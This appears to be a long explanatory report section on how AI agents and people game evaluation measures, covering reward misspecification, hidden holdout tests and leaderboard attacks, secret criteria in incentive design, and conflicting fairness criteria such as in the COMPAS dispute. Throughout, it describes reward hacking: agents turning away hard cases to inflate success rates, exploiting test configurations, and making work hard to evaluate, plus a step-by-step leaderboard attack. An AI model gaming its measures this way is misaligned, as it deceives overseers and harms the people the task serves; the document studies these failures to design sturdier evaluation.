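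The traffic example comes from an earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed measures. In five cases, larger agents did worse on the target. At the junction, small models let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving, but the people in the stopped car never got anywhere. As in the advice service, the agent raised an average by keeping out the cases that would have lowered it.

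Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the measure and the target were strongly correlated. The correlation was negative only at the junction. Laidlaw and colleagues, using a model of human driving, found a positive correlation between speed and the target in this kind of traffic. The two papers calculated the correlation differently, one over whole runs and the other over individual moments, but they also used different drivers. A correlation found in one agent's behaviour may not hold for another agent.

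### What measures may share

Measures of different things can still depend on the same data or the same people. The table lists six kinds of dependence that would let one action raise several of the city's measures and, for each kind, a measure that should be unaffected by it.

| What the measures share | An action that exploits it | A measure outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Data source: all use the case log | Record an application as a success once it is sent | Payments in bank records |
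| Raters: the same people or model judge every case | Learn which phrases they like | Re-examination by another authority's caseworkers |
| Population filter: all cover accepted cases only | Turn hard cases away | Outcomes for everyone who applied |
| Time horizon: all readings come within a week | Rush through claims that later fail | Money received after six months |
| Custodian: one office can edit every record | Delete or relabel bad cases | Records that a separate office holds |
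| Presentation: every reading depends on someone's impression | Write warm, confident letters whatever the advice | The amount paid compared with the amount due |

Pan and colleagues give an example of a population filter from traffic policy. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets, where it has no sensors. More highway measures, such as journey times or fuel use, would not reveal the congestion there.

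The effect of presentation is easy to overlook because the people behind the measures may be separate and honest. Residents fill in the survey, other residents decide whether to complain, and staff decide whether to overrule. They don't confer, and the city may treat them as independent sources. But a confident letter can reassure all of them, including those who received bad advice. Replacing one respondent with another wouldn't help much. A payment record would help more because it doesn't depend on how confident the letter sounded.

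Few measures avoid all six problems. Bank records don't depend on the case log or the tone of the letters, but if the city checks them only for accepted cases, they have the same population filter as the other measures. The city should therefore check each new measure against the columns instead of assuming that a new data source makes it independent.

### Work that no measure covers

An agent can also do harm without any trick, by moving effort from unmeasured work to measured work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, an employer pays a worker a fixed wage plus a reward for each point of measured performance, and the worker decides how much effort to put into each part of the job. One of the paper's examples is a teacher whose pupils take tests in basic skills but not in higher-order thinking.

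The best reward per point depends on how much unmeasured work it displaces. If the measure is free of noise, the formula for two tasks is

α = B₁ − dB₂

where α is the reward, B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured task, and d is the unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If the tasks are equally valuable and d is 0.5, the best reward is half what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If the unmeasured task is three times as valuable, α is −0.5, so the employer should not reward test scores at all. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and a stronger reward makes sense. With a risk-averse worker, noise in the measure shrinks the reward towards zero.

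Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which a fixed wage is best. A building contractor divides time between finishing punctually and taking care over details. The homeowner can measure only punctuality, but the job is worthless without care over details. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it, so any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from the details.

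Optimising an AI agent for a score has an effect similar to that of a wage on a worker. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI and conclude that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its score leaves out. In their version, the agent's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on how far training has made it pursue the real goal for its own sake.

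The effect of adding measures depends on the weight they get. Suppose five tasks matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives equal weight to the score and the real goal. Ideally, each task would get 20% of the effort. If the evaluator measures one task at its true weight, that task gets 50% and each of the others gets 12.5%. If the evaluator measures a second task at the same weight, each of the three unmeasured tasks falls to 9.1%. With four tasks measured, the unmeasured one gets 5.9%. Total quality falls from 94.9% of the best possible with one measure to 94.4% with two, then rises to 97.6% with four.

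If the evaluator instead divides a constant total weight among the measures, each unmeasured task gets 13.3% of the effort with two measures and 13.8% with four. Total quality is then 98.0% of the best possible with two measures and 99.7% with four. At least in this example, an evaluator who adds a measure should reduce the weight on the others.

Wang and Huang argue that measures cover a smaller share of quality as agents gain tools, because each tool can interact with every other. If a fifth of all pairs of tools interact in a way that matters, ten tools create 19 aspects of quality and forty create 196. An evaluator who adds one measure per tool would cover 53% of these aspects with ten tools and 20% with forty. These percentages assume that each interaction needs its own measure. Checking whether the right money arrived covers many interactions at once, although Wang and Huang object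 that a single score lets the agent do worse on some aspects as long as the total rises.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that paying people on a measure other than the employer's real objective generally gives them the wrong incentives, even if they don't mind risk, so noise in the measure isn't the cause. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) treats a measure's distortion and its risk as separate properties. Averaging several measures reduces the noise that creates risk, but it reduces distortion only if the new measures encourage different actions from the old ones.

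### Testing a portfolio by gaming it on purpose

Ordinary data doesn't show how measures respond to gaming, so evaluators can game them deliberately to find out. Wang and Huang propose a similar test for automated scorers whose workings are hidden, which is to change one aspect of an output and see how the score moves. They don't report a trial, and their procedure examines one scorer at a time, but an evaluator could extend it to a whole portfolio of measures.

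The city would list the gaming actions it knows about and apply them one at a time, on copies of past records or in a simulation, since it shouldn't turn real applicants away for a test. For each action, it would record how much effort the agent needs and how much every measure changes, in standard deviations of that measure's ordinary variation. It would also test a few changes it knows to be real improvements, because a measure that never moves is hard to game but can't detect improvement.

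The results fill in the table of actions against measures with measured values. The city can then look for any easy action, or mix of actions, that scores at least as well on every measure as a real improvement does. If it finds one, it could add a measure that gets worse when the agent takes that action. For example, the share of all applicants helped falls when the service turns people away. The city could also prevent the agent from taking the action, for example by leaving intake to staff. Adding another measure that rises with the same action would not help, even if its errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other measures.

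The trick that a portfolio of measures handles worst matters more than its average performance. Suppose a portfolio catches nineteen tricks out of twenty, and the last one raises every measure with little effort. It would be accurate to report that the portfolio resists 95% of known gaming, but an agent that searches well will end up using the twentieth trick.

Past records are enough to test some actions but not others. The city can delete the hard cases from last year's log and recalculate every score in an afternoon. But the log doesn't show how residents would have reacted to more confident letters. To test that, the city would need volunteers or simulated residents, and simulated residents may not react like real ones. The results also depend on the size of the action. Turning away five applicants might leave every measure within its normal range, but turning away 200 would change them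 all greatly.

The test's main gap is that it covers only actions someone has thought of, so it would have missed the tricks of Anthropic's agents. Letting another AI agent search for tricks would lengthen the list, but a weaker agent may miss what a stronger one finds. In four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the model passed a certain size, and the change was hard to predict from smaller models. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial proof, that beyond some level of ability an agent gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from doing it better. If the city filled in its table using last year's agent, the table could therefore be out of date for this year's.

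## Theory: what hiding a measure achieves and how feedback gives it away

A hidden measure can catch tricks that nobody thought to test for. If the city never mentions its check on residents' accounts, the agent has no reason to try to raise its score on that check and no scores to learn from. The city can also compare this measure, which nobody has optimised, with the four the agent sees. If satisfaction has risen but payments haven't, something is wrong, even if the city can't yet tell what.

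Suppose 10% of an agent's methods really work. This proportion comes from the opening scenario of *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post about testing AI systems for hidden faults. Suppose also that a hidden check passes 90% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 methods, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass, so a method that passes has a 50% chance of working. If good methods are rarer and the check is weaker, hiding it achieves little. For example, if 1% of methods work and they are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a pass raises a method's chance of working from 1% to about 2%.

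These figures assume that nobody built the methods to pass the check. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why this matters with the example of searching for a French speaker. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if a poster advertises the phrase and a large cash prize in advance, people will get a chatbot to translate it, and success no longer shows who speaks the language. Similarly, if the agent learned what the city's check looks for and 60% of its bad methods passed, a method that passed would have only a 14% chance of working.

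Hiding a measure also has a drawback, because the agent can't use it to find better methods. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. A city with only one measure that is hard to fake would have to choose between using it to guide the agent and using it to check the agent.

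### Guessable measures and shared weaknesses

An agent may work out a hidden measure without seeing any scores. The city's agent knows that the service exists to get people their money, so it could easily guess that someone will eventually check bank accounts. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models searching for better programs exploited the configurations used to test them, without being prompted to cheat.

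Measures that are easy to fake most need to be kept secret, because a correct guess does them the most damage. An agent that guesses the city will send a second satisfaction survey can write warmer letters, whereas if it guesses that the city will check payments, the simplest way to do well may still be to get residents paid.

Hiding also fails if the hidden measure shares a weakness with the visible ones, even if the agent doesn't know it exists. Suppose a trick raises every visible measure by 3 standard deviations without improving the target. A hidden measure that responds just as strongly also rises by 3, so the city sees no gap. One that responds half as strongly rises by 1.5, so the city sees a gap but may still conclude that the service has improved. Only a hidden measure that doesn't respond to the trick shows that the target hasn't improved. When the advice service turned away its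 hard cases, for example, the success rate among accepted cases would have risen whether or not the agent could see that rate.

### How answers about a hidden test add up

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem with held-out data. Organisers score entries on hidden cases and publish a ranking, and competitors use their scores to prepare their next entries. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model after seeing a score, the model comes to depend on those hidden cases. The model's published score can then keep improving while its performance on new cases doesn't.

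*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

1. The attacker submits 150 random answer sheets and sees each score.
2. The attacker keeps the sheets that scored at least 50%, which will be about 75 of them.
3. For each question, the attacker submits the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

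Each kept sheet is right on about 51.3% of the questions, slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The final sheet scores about 59%, but it would score 50% on fresh questions. Submitting the best of the 150 random sheets would give about 54%.

If the attacker fixes k questions before seeing any answers, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n), where n is the number of hidden cases. If the questions are adaptive, meaning each can depend on earlier answers, the error can grow as √(k / n). For k = 150 and n = 1,000, the formulas give 0.07 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. They omit constants, so they show how fast the error grows rather than how large it will be. By the same rough calculation, an evaluator facing 150 adaptive questions would need about 30,000 hidden cases to be as safe as one facing 150 fixed questions with 1,000 cases.

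An analyst can cause this problem without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015) generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hidden cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst picked attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same hidden set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases.

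They also give a simple bound on how much feedback can weaken a hidden test. The k yes-or-no answers an analyst receives can form at most 2^k different sequences, and each could have led to a different method. If the test has a probability β of misjudging any one method chosen in advance, its probability of misjudging the method the analyst ends up with is at most 2^k β.

With 1,000 cases, the probability that a fixed method's test score is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 4 in a billion. After 20 pass-or-fail verdicts, that limit rises to 0.4%. After 28, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. An exact score on 1,000 cases carries about as much information as ten verdicts, so three exact scores also push the limit past 100%. This is the worst case, and a typical agent would make the test less inaccurate than this.

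### Two ways to reveal less

Far fewer histories are possible if nearly every answer is the same. For example, if the evaluator gives up to 150 verdicts but stops after the third alarm, there are fewer than 600,000 possible histories, and the chance of misjudging the final method by more than 0.1 is at most about 0.2%. Dwork and colleagues' main algorithm, Thresholdout, makes most answers uninformative in a similar way.

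1. The evaluator gives the agent a training set and keeps a hidden set. It chooses a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget of alarms.
2. The agent submits a method, and the evaluator works out its average score on both sets.
3. If the averages differ by less than the tolerance, give or take some random noise, the evaluator returns the training average. The agent could have calculated this itself.
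4. If they differ by more, the evaluator returns the hidden average with some noise added and deducts one alarm from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from overfitting and estimated its accuracy to within the tolerance. When 20 of the attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions the evaluator can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden cases, as long as few questions trigger alarms. But the constants are large, so for 150 methods, ten alarms and 95% confidence that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth, the theorem requires about 14 million hidden cases. The experiment worked with 10,000 by using weaker settings than the proof requires.

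Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, keeps only an accurate record of the best result so far.

1. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 0.05, and starts with no record.
2. The agent submits a method, and the evaluator scores it on the hidden cases.
3. If the score beats the record by more than the margin, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, as the new record.
4. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old record.

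If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, the record can change only about twenty times, however many methods the agent submits. In the random-sheet attack, the agent would therefore learn almost nothing from most submissions. The table compares how the error grows when there are 1,000 hidden cases, again leaving out constants.

| How the evaluator answers | Formula | 150 methods | 15,000 methods |
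|---|---|---|---|
| All methods fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive methods, every score published | √(k / n) | 0.39 | Over 1, so no guarantee |
| Adaptive methods, Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can improve on the growth rate in the top row, even when the methods are fixed. They also ran the attack on 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard soon greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy, while a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin stayed within the error expected from chance. On 1,785 real entries to a photo-quality competition, the two leaderboards produced nearly the same top ten, so honest competitors would have lost little under the Ladder.

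Running many copies of an agent weakens this protection. According to the calculation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Wen and colleagues' copies shared what they learned through a forum. If nine copies did this and each had its own record, the evaluator would need nine times as many cases to keep the same guarantee. The evaluator could avoid this by treating the nine copies as one competitor.

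A metric portfolio creates a similar problem. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that many more submissions can set a record when there are several rankings. Each of the three redesigns compared earlier came first under a different rule, so a city that published a record for each rule could have given the agent three informative answers instead of one. The city would reveal less by publishing a single verdict under a rule it chose in advance.

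In practice, reuse often does less harm than the worst case suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests that AI research agents may be partly protected because their successful strategies are simple. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that analysts who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

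Thresholdout and the Ladder protect against luck in the choice of hidden cases but, like fresh cases, do not correct a weakness in the measure itself.

### Choosing a winner on a hidden test

Using a hidden test to choose between methods can inflate the winner's score, even if the evaluator never tells the agent any scores. Suppose the agent proposes 150 equally good methods, and the city picks the one that does best on its hidden check. If the check's errors are normally distributed and independent between methods, the winner's score will be 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, as it would be on a visible measure. If the city first uses the visible measures to narrow the field to five, and the hidden check's errors are unrelated to theirs, the excess falls to 1.2 standard deviations. If the city chooses one method first and runs the hidden check only on that one, there is no excess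 on average.

Choosing a winner also gives the agent feedback, and naming one out of 150 conveys about as much information as seven yes-or-no answers. If the next round starts from that winner, the new methods inherit whatever made it do well on the hidden check, including any way it happened to exploit a flaw in the check. After several rounds, the hidden check has become a development measure, although the agent has never seen it.

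Selecting methods with a hidden measure is still worthwhile, since it can reject those that only look good on the visible measures. But the evaluator then needs another measure for the final assessment. Chen and colleagues used their separate behavioural audit for this. The city could choose between methods by having outside caseworkers re-examine a sample of claims, then use the bank account check only on the chosen method.

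### When secrecy changes behaviour for the better

Economists have also studied secrecy as a way to make people spread their effort across tasks. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employee who has two tasks and knows which one is easier. The employer doesn't know, but wants both done. If the employer publishes how much each task pays, and pay rises in proportion to results, the employee will neglect the harder task. Ederer and colleagues prove that the employer can't fix this by offering a choice of such contracts. The employer can instead commit to a random draw that decides which task pays more, and keep the result secret until the work is done.

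Suppose the employee has ten hours, and an hour produces 1 point on the easier task or 0.9 on the harder one. The draw gives one task a weight of 80% and the other 20%. Spending all ten hours on the easier task earns either 8 or 2, an average of 5. Splitting the time equally earns 4.9 or 4.6, an average of 4.75. Someone who dislikes risk may accept the lower average to avoid a score of 2.

The employer has to pay for this, because people who dislike risk want higher wages for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is worth the price in three situations:

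- the employee only slightly prefers one task to the other
- the employee dislikes risk strongly and the measures contain little noise
- the noise is small, or affects both measures in much the same way.

A published contract is better if the employee has no private knowledge or isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort.

The condition about risk probably rules out much of the benefit for AI agents. An agent that maximises its expected score would choose 5 over 4.75, because it treats random weights as if they were their average. If the city trained the agent on the square root of the points, dividing the time would win. But a city that can choose the agent's objective could also use and publish a rule that rewards balance, such as the geometric mean. Random checks would still save money, since picking one of ten measures at random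 gives an agent that maximises its expected score the same incentive as averaging all ten.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether schools should announce what a test will cover, and compares this with telling drivers where the police are. The answer depends on how hard it is to learn the material or obey the limit. Suppose the city can audit advice on two of twenty benefits, and the agent loses 100 points for each audited benefit it gives bad advice on. If the city keeps its choice secret, the agent's expected loss is 10 points for each benefit it gives bad advice on.

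| Cost to the agent of giving good advice on one benefit | Audits secret | Audits announced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Good advice on all 20 | Good advice on 2 |
| 20 points | Good advice on none | Good advice on 2 |

Secrecy works far better when good advice takes little effort, because a small chance of an audit doesn't justify a lot of work. For the same reason, Lazear concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning difficult exactly what is required. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short, random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the policing strategy that minimises crime. A city where good advice takes a lot of effort could similarly pick two benefits at random each month, announce them and audit them thoroughly, so that no benefit is permanently neglected.

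### When secrecy harms the evaluator

These models assume that the evaluator wants people to respond to uncertainty by spreading their effort. But secrecy can backfire if the evaluator needs to predict how people will respond. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that knows applicants will adjust their figures to get a loan and sets its rule to allow for this.

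Suppose everyone with a true credit score of 0 or more will repay, and any applicant can add up to 2 points by tricks such as holding extra credit cards. The bank therefore sets the bar at 2. Everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes if it publishes the bar. If it keeps the bar secret and applicants believe it is 1.9, those with true scores between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9 and stop. The bank rejects them all, along with the few between 1.9 and 2 who saw no need to raise theirs. If true scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this error of 0.1 leads the bank to wrongly reject 48% of all applicants. If applicants believe the bar is 2.1, it wrongly rejects only 4%.

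Ghalme and colleagues call the extra mistakes the price of opacity. They prove that this price is positive whenever the share of people who get a different result because they don't know the rule is more than twice the error rate under the published rule. On data from a lending website, the price was about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few other people's results, and still about 4 points when they could learn from 4,096. The experiment used the website's own risk ratings, rather than actual repayment, to determine which applicants were creditworthy.

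Hiding the rule can also help the bank. If the bank can predict what applicants will believe, it can allow for that when it sets the rule. Secrecy is most harmful to an evaluator that hides its rule but assumes everyone will act as if they knew it.

Later work reaches similar conclusions for evaluators that keep updating their rules. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that an evaluator that picks rules at random can do better by revealing each pick before people respond, the opposite of Ederer and colleagues' advice. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding the rule can multiply the upper limit on the number of mistakes the evaluator makes. Partial disclosure is sometimes best. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), for example, a lender might reveal that it ignores collateral but hide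 the rest of its rule.

The city could make the same mistake as the bank. Suppose its hidden check counts only payments into bank accounts, and the agent finds a good way to help residents without accounts collect their money in cash. The check would count those residents as failures, and the city might reject a method that works.

### The fairness objection to secret criteria

Secret criteria also harm people who would have met them. Under the secret lending rule, when applicants had little information, about half of the creditworthy people who would have got a loan under a published rule were refused one. Ghalme and colleagues also followed individual users of the website, assuming each learned the rule from the results of people near them in its social network. One woman would have got a loan on her true figures, but she changed them because the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew,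 and she was then refused too. Another paid for changes she didn't need. People with few connections did worse because they knew less, although their finances may have been just as good.

This objection is strongest when the secret criterion decides a person's case. The city uses its hidden check to judge the agent, and no resident loses a claim by failing it. But if the city used a secret count of overrulings to appraise individual advisers, those advisers could reasonably complain that nobody had told them what was expected.

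One reply is to disclose the goal but hide how it will be measured. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. Similarly, the city could announce that it will check whether residents receive what they are owed, whether both language groups do equally well, and whether staff can overrule the agent freely. It would keep secret which records it will use, whose cases it will sample and when. This is fair only if the hidden measure tests nothing outside the published goal, and the check that ignored cash payments would fail that condition. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that complete opacity isn't always in the evaluator's interest, and suggests that regulators limit how vague a rule may be while leaving some freedom within that limit.

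Another reply is to keep the instrument secret while the agent works and publish it afterwards. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, has a frozen set of 68 hidden scenarios and recommends releasing scenarios late, rotating them, and retiring any that leak. If the city publishes a digital fingerprint of its sealed protocol at the start, anyone can later confirm that the protocol didn't change. But residents and staff can dispute the standard only after the agent has worked under it. The city also needs a new instrument for the next round, and finding another independent measure of whether people are better off is much harder than writing new test questions.

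## Theory: fairness measures and other measures that cannot all be satisfied

The city's portfolio includes a fairness gap. There are several reasonable ways to calculate it, and a system usually can't close the gap under all of them at once.

Suppose the city's agent checks benefit applications before residents send them. It flags the forms it expects to contain a mistake, and those residents have to bring their documents to an extra appointment. If the agent flags a correct form (a false positive), the resident waits for nothing. If it misses a mistake (a false negative), the benefits office later refuses the claim. The city could ask for three kinds of equality between its two language groups:

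- Calibration concerns the agent's risk scores. Of the forms that it gives a 40% chance of containing a mistake, 40% should contain one, in both groups.
- Predictive parity concerns the flags. The share of flags that turn out to be right, called the positive predictive value or PPV, should be the same in both groups.
- Equal error rates concern the residents. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct forms that the agent flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of forms with mistakes that it misses. Each should be the same in both groups.

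### Why the criteria conflict

The base rate, p, is the share of forms that contain a mistake. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting. The agent rightly flags pN(1 − FNR) of N forms. For each right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is the product of these two expressions. Dividing that by the number of correct forms, (1 − p)N, gives the false-positive rate.

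Suppose each group sends in 600 forms. People in group B need interpreters, but the form comes only in the city's main language, so 50% of their forms contain a mistake, compared with 30% in group A. In both groups, 60% of the forms the agent flags contain a mistake (its PPV), and the agent misses 30% of the forms that contain one (its FNR).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Forms with a mistake | 180 | 300 |
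| Mistakes the agent flags | 126 | 210 |
| All flags | 210 | 350 |
| Correct forms the agent flags | 84 | 140 |
| All correct forms | 420 | 300 |
| **False-positive rate** | **20%** | **47%** |

The agent finds the same share of mistakes in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But a group B resident who filled in the form correctly is more than twice as likely as a group A resident who did so to face an unnecessary appointment. The city could equalise the false-positive rates only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

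*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. The three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for forms with mistakes, and equal average scores across groups for correct forms. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

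To see why, let y be the average score of forms with mistakes and x the average score of correct forms. Under calibration, each group's average score equals its base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p. For group A this is 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3, and for group B it is 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

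The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms, because it holds no matter who or what assigns the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to settle the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe, to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's 2016 article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

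| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Each side was right about the criterion it had chosen. Because the groups' base rates differed (51% and 39%), the tool could not meet every criterion at once. Even if both groups had had the average PPV and FNR for all defendants, their false-positive rates would have been 42% and 26%.

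Chouldechova calculates how this affects sentencing. Under a simple policy that gives the longest penalty to defendants labelled high-risk and the shortest to everyone else, the gap between groups in average penalty is the gap in their error rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the label adds a year, black defendants who don't reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who don't.

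The base rates are also measures, and they can be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica built its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This mistake affects the predictive values but hardly changes the error rates. The records also count arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates will differ more than behaviour does.

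### How far approximate fairness is possible

Few people would insist that two rates match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, ask what becomes possible if each rate may differ between groups by a small tolerance γ. For false positives, false negatives and overall accuracy, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that remain possible is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

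where d is the difference in base rates and is at least 2γ. With base rates 20 points apart, a tolerance of one point leaves 19% of the combinations and a tolerance of five points leaves 75%.

The result is harder to work out when PPV replaces accuracy, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions by computer. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions on their grid rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

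In the COMPAS case, the identity would allow PPVs of 59% and 64%, false-negative rates of 45% and 50%, and false-positive rates of 25% and 30%, with no gap above five points. The theorem therefore didn't force the error gaps to be as wide as they were. But narrowing them would probably have required a higher cut-off for black defendants, which some people would call unfair in itself.

The city's agent would have more trouble, because tolerance is most useful when the system is already accurate. With PPVs of 60% and 65%, it would have to miss about 70% of the mistakes in group A and 75% in group B to keep all three gaps within five points. With PPVs of 80% and 85%, it could do so while missing 30% and 35%, and its false-positive rates would be about 7.5% and 11.5%.

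Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, using a program that was given the true outcomes, for selections of people in which all three rates nearly matched without making the selection less precise. For employment in New York, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50% across racial groups, the program found such a selection whatever number of people had to be selected. For a Ukrainian school exam in German, where base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, it never found one. Because the program had the true outcomes, its successes show that fair selections exist, but not that a model that has to predict them could find those selections.

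Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that their three conditions can be almost exactly satisfied only when prediction is almost perfect or base rates are almost equal. The two results are compatible because a five-point tolerance is far from exact. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) offers another way out by defining Spanning, a criterion weaker than calibration that is consistent with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

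### Whether every criterion is a requirement of fairness

Some philosophers reply that several of these criteria aren't requirements of fairness, so a system that fails them may still be fair. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues this about equal false-positive rates. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues it about every criterion except perhaps calibration.

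Hedden imagines that each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and that a predictor uses only this chance as the person's risk score. Nobody could predict better. In a simplified version of his case, one room has ten people whose coins have a 90% chance of heads and ten whose coins have a 10% chance. In another room, the chances are 60% and 40%. The base rate is 50% in both rooms. If the predictor expects heads whenever the chance is above half, its false-positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and its PPV is 90% in the first and 60% in the second, because the second room's coins are harder to predict. In Hedden's own version, the predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria he considers, all except calibration.

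He judges predictions rather than the decisions people base on them, and he allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. *People are not coins* (2022) replies that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that a failure of calibration is unfair in some contexts but not in others, so an example where it is unfair doesn't show that it is unfair elsewhere.

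Even if Hedden is right, the city shouldn't rely on calibration alone. The agent could give every form from group A a score of 30% and every form from group B a score of 50%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but if the city flagged every form above 40%, it would send everyone in group B to an extra appointment and nobody in group A. In a talk abstract included in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, Goel warns that calibration offers little guarantee of equitable decisions, and that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

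### What conflict does to gaming

Conflicting measures can make gaming harder because a trick that satisfies one often fails another. An agent that scores every form at its group's base rate, 30% or 50%, passes on calibration, but a cutoff between those scores gives false-positive rates of 0% in one group and 100% in the other. An agent that flags every form has equal error rates in both groups, but 30% of its flags are correct in one group and 50% in the other.

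However, the agent can avoid the conflict by changing the base rates. Suppose the service quietly turns away 171 of the 300 group B residents whose forms contain mistakes. The base rate in group B falls to 30%, and all the criteria can now be met at once, although the agent is no better at finding mistakes. Relabelling 120 of those mistakes as correct in the records would have the same effect.

The identity provides a check against this. Suppose the agent reports a PPV of 60%, an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 20% for both groups. Those figures are possible only if 30% of the forms in each group contain a mistake. If outside caseworkers examine a sample of everyone who applied and find mistakes in half of group B's forms, the agent's figures must be wrong or leave people out.

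### Choosing the flattering measure or group

Conflict between criteria also helps whoever writes the report. If every system fails some criterion, a failure is no longer alarming, and the reporter can present a criterion the system passes. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call this inter-metric fairness hacking. They also describe an intra-metric form, in which the reporter keeps one criterion but chooses which groups to compare. They don't accuse either side in the COMPAS dispute of doing this on purpose.

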